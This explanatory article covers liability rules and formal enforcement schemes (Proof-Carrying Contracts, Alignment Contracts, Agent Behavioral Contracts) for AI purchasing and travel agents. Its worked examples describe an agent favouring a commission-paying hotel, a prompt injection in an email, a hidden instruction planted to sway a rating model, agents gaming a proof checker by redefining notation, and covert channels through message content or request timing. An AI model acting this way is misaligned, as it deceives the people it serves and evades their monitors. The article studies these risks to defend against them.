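Consumers in the EU have a different remedy. They can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the agent chose badly. This right wouldn't help with the holiday, because it excludes flights and hotel bookings for particular dates.

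OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids part of the difficulty by asking the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time is little more than a faster checkout button. Most consumer rules don't cover the company buying servers, so its right to return them depends on the contract.

### Legal and technical enforcement compared

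| | Courts and arbitrators | Permission checks and escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often months or years | Milliseconds for a check; days for escrow with time to object |
| Cost | High for each dispute, low if everyone performs | Some cost for every deal, including money tied up |
| Reach across borders | Need an identifiable party with assets they can reach | Work wherever both sides use the same system |
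| Unforeseen events | Can interpret the contract and weigh the circumstances | Follow the written rules unless a person can intervene |
| Effect on a breach | Mostly compensate afterwards | Can prevent one, within what the program controls |

A lawsuit can cost more than a valid claim is worth. Suppose the company owes the seller $9,500, and the seller has a 60% chance of winning and collecting the money, so the claim is worth $5,700 on average. If suing would cost $6,000 that the seller can't recover, the seller won't sue, and a company that knows this has little reason to fear a lawsuit. With the same odds and costs, a $95,000 claim would be worth $57,000, and the seller could credibly threaten to sue. Technical enforcement therefore adds most to small deals between strangers.

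The problem is worse when the company behind the agent is in another country, where a court judgment may have little effect. More than 170 countries have signed a convention under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. To enforce either a judgment or an award, the seller has to know which company is behind the agent.

The two kinds of enforcement can also reach different results on the same deal. The Model Law accepts contracts written in computer code, and terms that depend on changing data such as an oracle's report. But the UNCITRAL guide notes that code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere. If a smart contract refunds the company because a storm delayed the servers by a day, but the written agreement excuses storm delays, the seller could still sue for the price. Automatic settlement then determines who holds the money during the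 dispute, and holding it is a considerable advantage if suing is expensive.

### Proposals for new rules

Wagman wants lawmakers or industry to decide in advance who pays when an agent stays within its spending limit but goes against the user's wishes. The loss could fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Card payments set a precedent when chip cards arrived, because the party that had not adopted the technology became liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing payment standards will agree on such a rule voluntarily, because each would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

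It is hard to tell which party could have prevented a mistake at the lowest cost. If the agent buys servers that don't fit the company's racks, the employee may have omitted the measurements, the model may have failed to use them, or the seller's page may have been unclear. A simple rule would sometimes hold a party liable for a mistake it couldn't have prevented, while a detailed rule would require the kind of investigation that the rule was supposed to avoid.

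Existing law may also be flexible enough. UNCITRAL made article 8 optional because some of its drafters thought a special rule unnecessary and feared it would interfere with national contract law. A special rule could also leave a country with different rules for contracts made by people and by machines. Businesses can instead settle the matter in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, are drafting standard terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL, although the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them. Such terms suit regular trading partners better than strangers, whose agents may never agree on them.

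Wagman also proposes a duty of loyalty, like a financial adviser's, which would require agents' providers to disclose payments from sellers and serve the user's interests. This would address the vendor that earns a commission on servers. Disclosure is relatively easy to enforce, but it is much harder to prove that an agent chose a product because of a commission when the product was also a reasonable choice.

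Clear liability would make it easier to sell insurance, since insurers could tell whose losses they were covering. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 0.5% chance per year of losing $10,000 through an agent's mistake. An insurer would expect 50 claims totalling $500,000, so if the mistakes are independent, a premium of $50 per company would cover them before expenses. But if all the companies use the same model and one prompt injection works against every agent, the insurer owes $100 million. It would need to cap its total exposure or spread it over customers with different models. Insurance could also make companies less careful, so a policy might require spending limits and make the company pay the first part of any loss.

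A more radical idea is to make the agent itself legally responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make them liable for damage they caused. Supporters of such a status argue that an injured party could claim directly from the machine's own funds, without working out which of several companies was at fault. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, partly because manufacturers could use the status to escape responsibility.

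Giving an agent legal personality would protect the seller only up to the value of what the agent owned. A company could give its agent legal personality and $500, let it order servers for $9,500, and leave the seller with a claim against an agent that couldn't pay. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold enough money or insurance to cover its orders. But the money or insurance would then protect the seller, and a deposit or policy in the company's name could do the same without creating a new kind of legal person.

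## Contracts enforced by a proof for every action

Ciliberto and colleagues designed Proof-Carrying Contracts (PC2) to prevent breaches, whereas damages, deposits and insurance compensate for them afterward. PC2 combines attested execution, enforced limits and automatic payment. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call will not break the contract, and a program outside the agent checks the proof.

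### Proof-carrying code

PC2 adapts a technique from the 1990s for running software from untrusted sources. An operating system's kernel may need to run a program that someone else wrote, such as a network filter, without letting it damage the rest of the machine. In Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), the kernel publishes a safety policy that specifies, for example, which parts of memory a program may read and write. The program's developer attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. After checking the proof, the kernel can run the program at full speed without monitoring it.

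The untrusted developer has the harder job of finding a proof, which may take long searches and clever ideas. Checking the proof is mechanical. The kernel rejects invalid proofs, so a dishonest developer gains nothing by attaching one. Necula notes in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the check needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority.

Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will always behave well. It is much easier to prove that one hotel booking stays within a budget, so PC2 requires a separate proof for each action.

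### The travel contract

In the travel example from Ciliberto and colleagues, the agency's agent has to arrange a three-night trip and a visa for the family. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language. It has three *clauses*, which must hold at every moment:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000 of the family's money, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
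- Every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also has a *goal*, which is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. The agency earns €300 for reaching it. The family places this fee in escrow beforehand, separately from the travel budget, and gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint an *expert*, in this case a language model that rates hotels from photos and reviews using a fixed prompt. Under the contract, the model's recorded rating counts as the truth.

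The agency's agent runs inside the *Airlock*, a sandbox whose software both sides verify by remote attestation before signing. The Airlock holds the passport and the escrow, and the agent can affect the outside world only through the contract's five tools. The table shows a session in which the agent tries to favour a hotel that pays the agency a commission. It omits the bookings for the second and third nights.

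| What the agent requests | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, the agency's partner, for €260 | Refused | The hotel has no recorded rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | Rating of 5 | Asking for a rating breaks no clause |
| Rate it again | Rating of 5 | The Airlock returns the recorded answer |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | Rating of 8 | Asking for a rating breaks no clause |
| Book Hotel Aurora for €900 | Booked | The rating and the total are within the limits |
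| Send the passport to an address from an email | Refused | The address isn't the consulate's |
| Collect the fee | Refused | The visa is still pending |
| Send the passport to the consulate | Sent, and the consulate later grants the visa | The consulate is the approved recipient |
| Collect the fee | The agency receives €300 | The goal has been reached |

The email in the sixth row is a prompt injection disguised as a message from the visa office. The Airlock refuses both requests without detecting the attack or the agency's conflict of interest. In each case, the agent would have to prove a false statement, and a false statement has no valid proof. The agent receives the reason as an error message and can try something else.

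The last row protects both sides. The agency can't collect its fee early, and the family can't withhold the fee once the agent has proved that the goal has been reached.

### The statement behind a booking

To see what the agent has to prove, let *s* be a *state*, meaning everything the contract keeps track of at one moment, such as the money committed and the hotels' ratings. *C*(*s*) means that *s* satisfies all the clauses. Each tool comes with a *model*, a description of what it might do. *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* may pass through or end in state *s*′. A call is admissible if the model allows at least one result and every result it allows satisfies the clauses:

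*A*(*i*, *s*) = [there is an *s*′ with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′)] and [for every *s*′, if *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) then *C*(*s*′)].

Without the first condition, a call the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because it would have no results that could break a clause.

The agent may not see the whole state. The family's contract, for instance, hides the contents of the passport from it. If *v* is what the agent sees, its *obligation* is to prove that the call is admissible in every state that might lie behind *v*:

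Obl(*i*, *v*) = for every active state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*), *A*(*i*, *s*) holds.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a hotel either refuses a booking request, which changes nothing, or confirms it, which adds a booking to the records. For Hotel Aurora at €900, with nothing spent so far, the agent has to prove that both results satisfy the clauses. A refusal does, because the state already satisfied them. A confirmation requires 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7, both of which are true. For Hotel Belvedere, a confirmation would add a booking without a qualifying rating, so the statement the agent has to prove is false.

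The Airlock writes the proof obligation itself, because an agent that supplied both the statement and the proof could prove something trivial. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents did this by redefining the notation in a system that accepted proofs.

Checking proofs makes PC2 more flexible than a fixed rule. A permission system could protect the €2,000 budget by allowing at most €600 per night, but it would refuse a plan that spends €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the next two, a total of only €1,900. PC2 allows this plan because each booking keeps the total within the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule using the same tool models and view of the state could allow a call whose obligation is false. PC2 can therefore allow everything any such rule allows, provided the agent finds the proofs.

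### What happens between calls

The world may change while the agent works on a proof. Prices rise, emails arrive and deadlines approach. The Airlock therefore repeatedly runs a small control program between the agent's calls. The program can wait, correct a problem or end the contract.

A cloud-computing example from Ciliberto and colleagues, with numbers invented here, shows how the control program decides when to stop an agent's jobs. A company gives an agent $10,000 for computing jobs that cost up to $300 an hour and take up to two hours to stop. The clauses require a $600 reserve at all times to cover those two hours. If the control program acts once an hour, it can safely wait another hour only if the bill is at most $9,100, because one more hour of running and two hours of stopping could add $900. At $9,200 it stops the jobs, and the final bill is at most $9,800.

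A proof based on an earlier view might no longer apply when the call runs. The agent therefore chooses a number *n* and proves that the call will still be admissible after up to *n* rounds of the control program. If more than *n* rounds pass before the Airlock has checked the proof, the request expires.

### The main theorems and their assumptions

The first theorem is that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. In symbols, *C*(*s*(τ)) holds at every time τ in that period, where *s*(τ) is the state at time τ. The proof is by induction on the operations. The contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses, each operation keeps them satisfied, and the next operation starts in the state where the last one ended.

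This concerns the Airlock's records, but the family cares about its money and passport. Let *w* be the real situation, and let ρ(*w*, *s*) mean that the records *s* describe it correctly. Two further conditions connect the records to the world. Every operation must keep ρ true, and correct records that satisfy the clauses must imply the protection the family wants:

ρ(*w*, *s*) and *C*(*s*) → Safe(*w*).

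A second theorem then shows that Safe(*w*(τ)) holds for the whole life of the contract. A third shows that a contract like the family's can end in only one of three ways: it never starts, the Airlock pays the agency after the agent has proved the goal, or the control program ends it on the agreed terms. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

The table gives the assumptions behind these results, with invented examples of how each could fail.

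| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a false proof that Hotel Belvedere has a rating of 7 |
| The tools' models cover everything that can happen to the records | A booking adds a €50 fee that the model leaves out |
| The control program starts the contract correctly and keeps its clauses | It waits too long and misses the deadline |
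| The Airlock runs as specified | Its host changes €260 to €2,600 after the proof has passed |
| The records stay true | A hotel cancels a room that the records list as reserved |
| The clauses and goal give the protection the parties want | The three hotels are in different cities |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | It has a copy of the family's card number |

None of the assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. The same guarantees apply to any isolated agent, so the parties don't have to examine a new model when the agency switches to one. The fourth assumption is doubtful if the agency hosts the Airlock itself, since it might then forge the attestation.

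Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the theory in Lean. The published code contains the definitions, explicit assumptions and machine-checked proofs. This gives strong evidence that the guarantees follow from the assumptions. Lean can't show that a particular hotel will keep its reservations, or that the family's clauses match what the family meant.

### Making records match real payments

A payment shows how a tool can keep its records accurate. Suppose the purchasing agent uses PC2 to order servers for $9,500, and the Airlock pays through a provider that issues single-use cards with spending limits. To keep the agent from spending the same money twice, the Airlock records the $9,500 in a ledger before requesting the card and never removes the entry, even if the request appears to fail.

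For each payment *j*, let *a*ⱼ be the amount charged, *u*ⱼ the card's limit and *r*ⱼ the amount in the ledger. Then

*a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ,

so a ledger total of at most $10,000 means that the real charges can't exceed $10,000 either. This remains true after the contract has ended, when late charges may still arrive. If the provider allowed charges of up to 5% above a card's limit, the Airlock would have to reserve $9,975.

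The second inequality depends on the Airlock's software, which someone can verify, but the first depends on the payment provider, which the parties can't verify in the same way. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to list every such dependency before signing and to record who is responsible for it, what evidence supports it, or that they accept the risk. They also want developers to package each tool with its model in reusable *capability modules*, so that one proof about the ledger can serve many contracts. Combining two modules requires a check that neither can change the other's records in unexpected ways.

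### Alignment Contracts, which need no proofs

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) uses a more restricted language in which software can always decide whether an action is allowed. Its main example is an agent that a security firm hires out to look for weaknesses in a client's websites. The agent may test only addresses under the client's domain, use only two kinds of web request, both of which read data, and make at most 10,000 requests. It may report its findings only to the operator's dashboard.

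A monitor asks five questions about each action:

1. Is the target within the permitted scope?
2. Does the contract allow this kind of action?
3. Is the action free of any explicit prohibition?
4. Would the running totals stay within their budgets?
5. Does every declared disclosure go to an approved recipient?

If all the answers are yes, the action goes ahead. When a permitted page redirects the agent to a similar-looking domain outside the scope, the monitor blocks the next request. It also blocks an injected instruction to send the findings to an attacker's website.

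The main theorem, Run(*P*) ⊨ *C*, is that for every finite sequence *P* of actions an agent might attempt, the actions the monitor lets through, Run(*P*), satisfy the contract *C*. David and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean. It assumes nothing about the agent, but it does assume that every action reaches the monitor with a correct description. For encrypted web traffic, the monitor has to inspect each request before encryption, because a check in the operating system's kernel can't distinguish a request that reads a page from one that submits data.

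This approach saves the agent the work of finding proofs, and the check takes little computation. Contracts are also easy to combine, and the combined contract allows only what both permit. If the company limits spending to $10,000 and a department limits it to $8,000, the combined limit is $8,000. But the guarantee covers the descriptions of actions, not their content. An agent could hide a secret in a permitted message or signal it through the timing of its requests. The contract also has no equivalent of PC2's goal, so completing the work doesn't release a payment. David and colleagues presented a formal model but did not test an implementation.

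### Agent Behavioral Contracts, which allow for mistakes

Some requirements, such as a professional tone, are too vague for either system to enforce perfectly. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard constraints, such as a spending limit, from soft ones that an agent may break briefly if it recovers. Under a contract with parameters *p*, δ and *k*, the agent has a probability of at least *p* of completing a session without breaking a hard constraint. It also has a probability of at least *p* of recovering within *k* steps every time the share of satisfied soft constraints falls below 1 − δ. If there are ten soft constraints, δ is 0.1 and *k* is 3, the agent can break one without having to recover, but once two are broken it has three steps to recover.

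Bhardwaj uses the example of an agent that complies at each step with probability 99% to show why recovery matters. Over 100 independent steps, the agent complies throughout with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each correction succeeds 95% of the time, the probability that the agent recovers from every violation is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. Recovery is a good standard for tone, but if an agent sends $40,000 to a stranger, behaving well in the next step doesn't reverse the payment.

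Bhardwaj tested the method on seven models giving financial advice in 420 six-turn sessions. On average, the models satisfied 97.3% of hard constraints with a contract and 96.1% without one. Mistral Large 3 still averaged 4.23 hard violations per session under a contract. In longer sessions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from all soft violations, but Mistral Large 3 recovered from only 17%.

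The software recorded 6.15 soft violations per session with a contract and 0.10 without, a difference that is hard to interpret. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. But according to the paper, the same software also examined the sessions without a contract afterwards. If so, either the agents broke more soft rules when they had a contract, or the two checks weren't equivalent.

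Probabilities are also difficult to combine. The first paper multiplied the reliabilities of agents that work together, which assumes that they fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption in 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. Suppose a company has a second copy of its agent check every order, and each copy misses 5% of errors. If the copies failed independently, both would miss 0.25% of errors. With the measured overlap, both would miss 4.7%, so the second copy would catch almost no additional errors. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. Using a model from a different vendor as well made no significant further difference.

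Bhardwaj and colleagues also developed a guarantee that doesn't assume independence. It is valid but can be weak. For one chain of four agents, it guaranteed only 24.6% reliability at first, and 41.2% after more detailed measurements of how the agents failed together.

| | Proof-Carrying Contracts | Alignment Contracts | Agent Behavioral Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | A proof that no modelled result breaks a clause | Five conditions on each action | Hard and soft constraints at each step |
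| Strength of the guarantee | Holds for any agent, if the assumptions hold | Holds for any agent, if the monitor sees every action correctly | Holds with a certain probability |
| Rules it can express | Any precise statement, and the verdicts of an agreed expert | Targets, kinds of action, totals and declared disclosures | Limits on actions, and qualities such as tone |
| Extra work for the agent | A proof for every call | None | Corrections after soft violations |
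| Evidence | Proofs in Lean | Proofs in Lean | 1,980 test sessions, as well as theory |

For the server purchase, the five conditions of an Alignment Contract are enough to enforce a list of sellers and a $10,000 limit. PC2 is worth its extra effort if the parties also want the payment to be released on proof of delivery, or if a fixed rule would block too many acceptable purchases. A probabilistic contract suits the agent's emails to the seller better than its payments.

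### Writing a contract that says what the parties mean

As with any enforced policy, a missing clause can allow an expensive mistake. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

The paper's travel contract has a similar gap. It would let the agent spend the entire €2,000 on one night at a partner hotel with a rating of 7, leaving no money for the other two nights and no way to reach the goal. The family would get its €300 escrow back but would still owe the hotel €2,000. A limit for each night would prevent this, but it would bring back the rigid rule that PC2 was meant to avoid. A better clause might reserve at least €300 for every night not yet booked. The first night could then cost up to €1,400, which still allows the €900 booking.

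The agency also risks losing its fee even if its agent does all its work properly, because the family gets the fee back if the consulate refuses the visa. The family may still be left with hotel bookings it can't use. A human lawyer might notice these problems, but they wouldn't make the proof checker reject the contract.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI agents could help by translating the parties' wishes into clauses, explaining the result in ordinary language and searching for outcomes that satisfy the contract but that nobody would want. For example, an agent could show the family a trip with one extremely expensive night, which would be more useful than asking them to read the formula. Reviewed templates would reduce the work for common purchases, but a template can still favour whoever wrote it. A party that relies on the other side's translation may also overlook an unfavourable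 clause.

### Finding proofs in time

Proving that an action stays within a budget takes simple arithmetic, which existing tools can do automatically. Harder clauses may require a specialised theorem-proving model, and no program can find a proof for every true statement. An agent that can't find a proof in time has to choose another action.

Allowing more time makes the statement harder to prove. Suppose the control program acts every ten seconds and the price of the servers can rise by up to $60 a minute. An agent that allows for 30 rounds has five minutes, but its proof has to cover a $300 price increase. It could still prove that an order at $9,500 stays within $10,000, but not one at $9,800.

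Ciliberto and colleagues report no test of how well PC2 works in practice. They propose measuring whether contracts capture the intended task, how long proofs take to find and check, how many requests expire, and what the whole system costs compared with other safeguards. The test must also count completed tasks, since a system that refused every request would never break a clause. Without these measurements, it is unclear whether PC2 would make a purchasing agent safer at an acceptable cost or mainly slow it down.

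### Delegated judgments, secrets and several agents

The expert can be the weakest part of a contract. A hotel could write its description to persuade the rating model, perhaps with a hidden instruction to answer "10". The agent could then give a valid proof that the hotel has a high rating. Recording the first answer stops the agent from asking again until it gets a more favorable one, but it also preserves a wrong answer. The parties can test the expert with misleading examples beforehand and specify when new evidence justifies another rating, though neither measure guarantees good judgment.

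Confidential information can leak in two ways. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads, even though every tool call has a proof. The parties can approve that company as a recipient or run the model in a protected environment. The contract can also reveal private terms, such as a company's $10,000 spending limit, because both parties sign it and can read the Airlock's log. The company with the limit could enforce it separately, but the published theory covers only one agent under one contract.

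The tools' models become more complicated when several agents share a resource. Suppose two purchasing agents share a $10,000 budget but have separate Airlocks. Each Airlock has to allow for anything the other agent might spend in the meantime. The company could give one agent $6,000 and the other $4,000, but then neither could place the $9,500 order. Ciliberto and colleagues leave shared resources to a second paper, along with chains of subcontracts, where an agent hires others and the original obligations must still hold.
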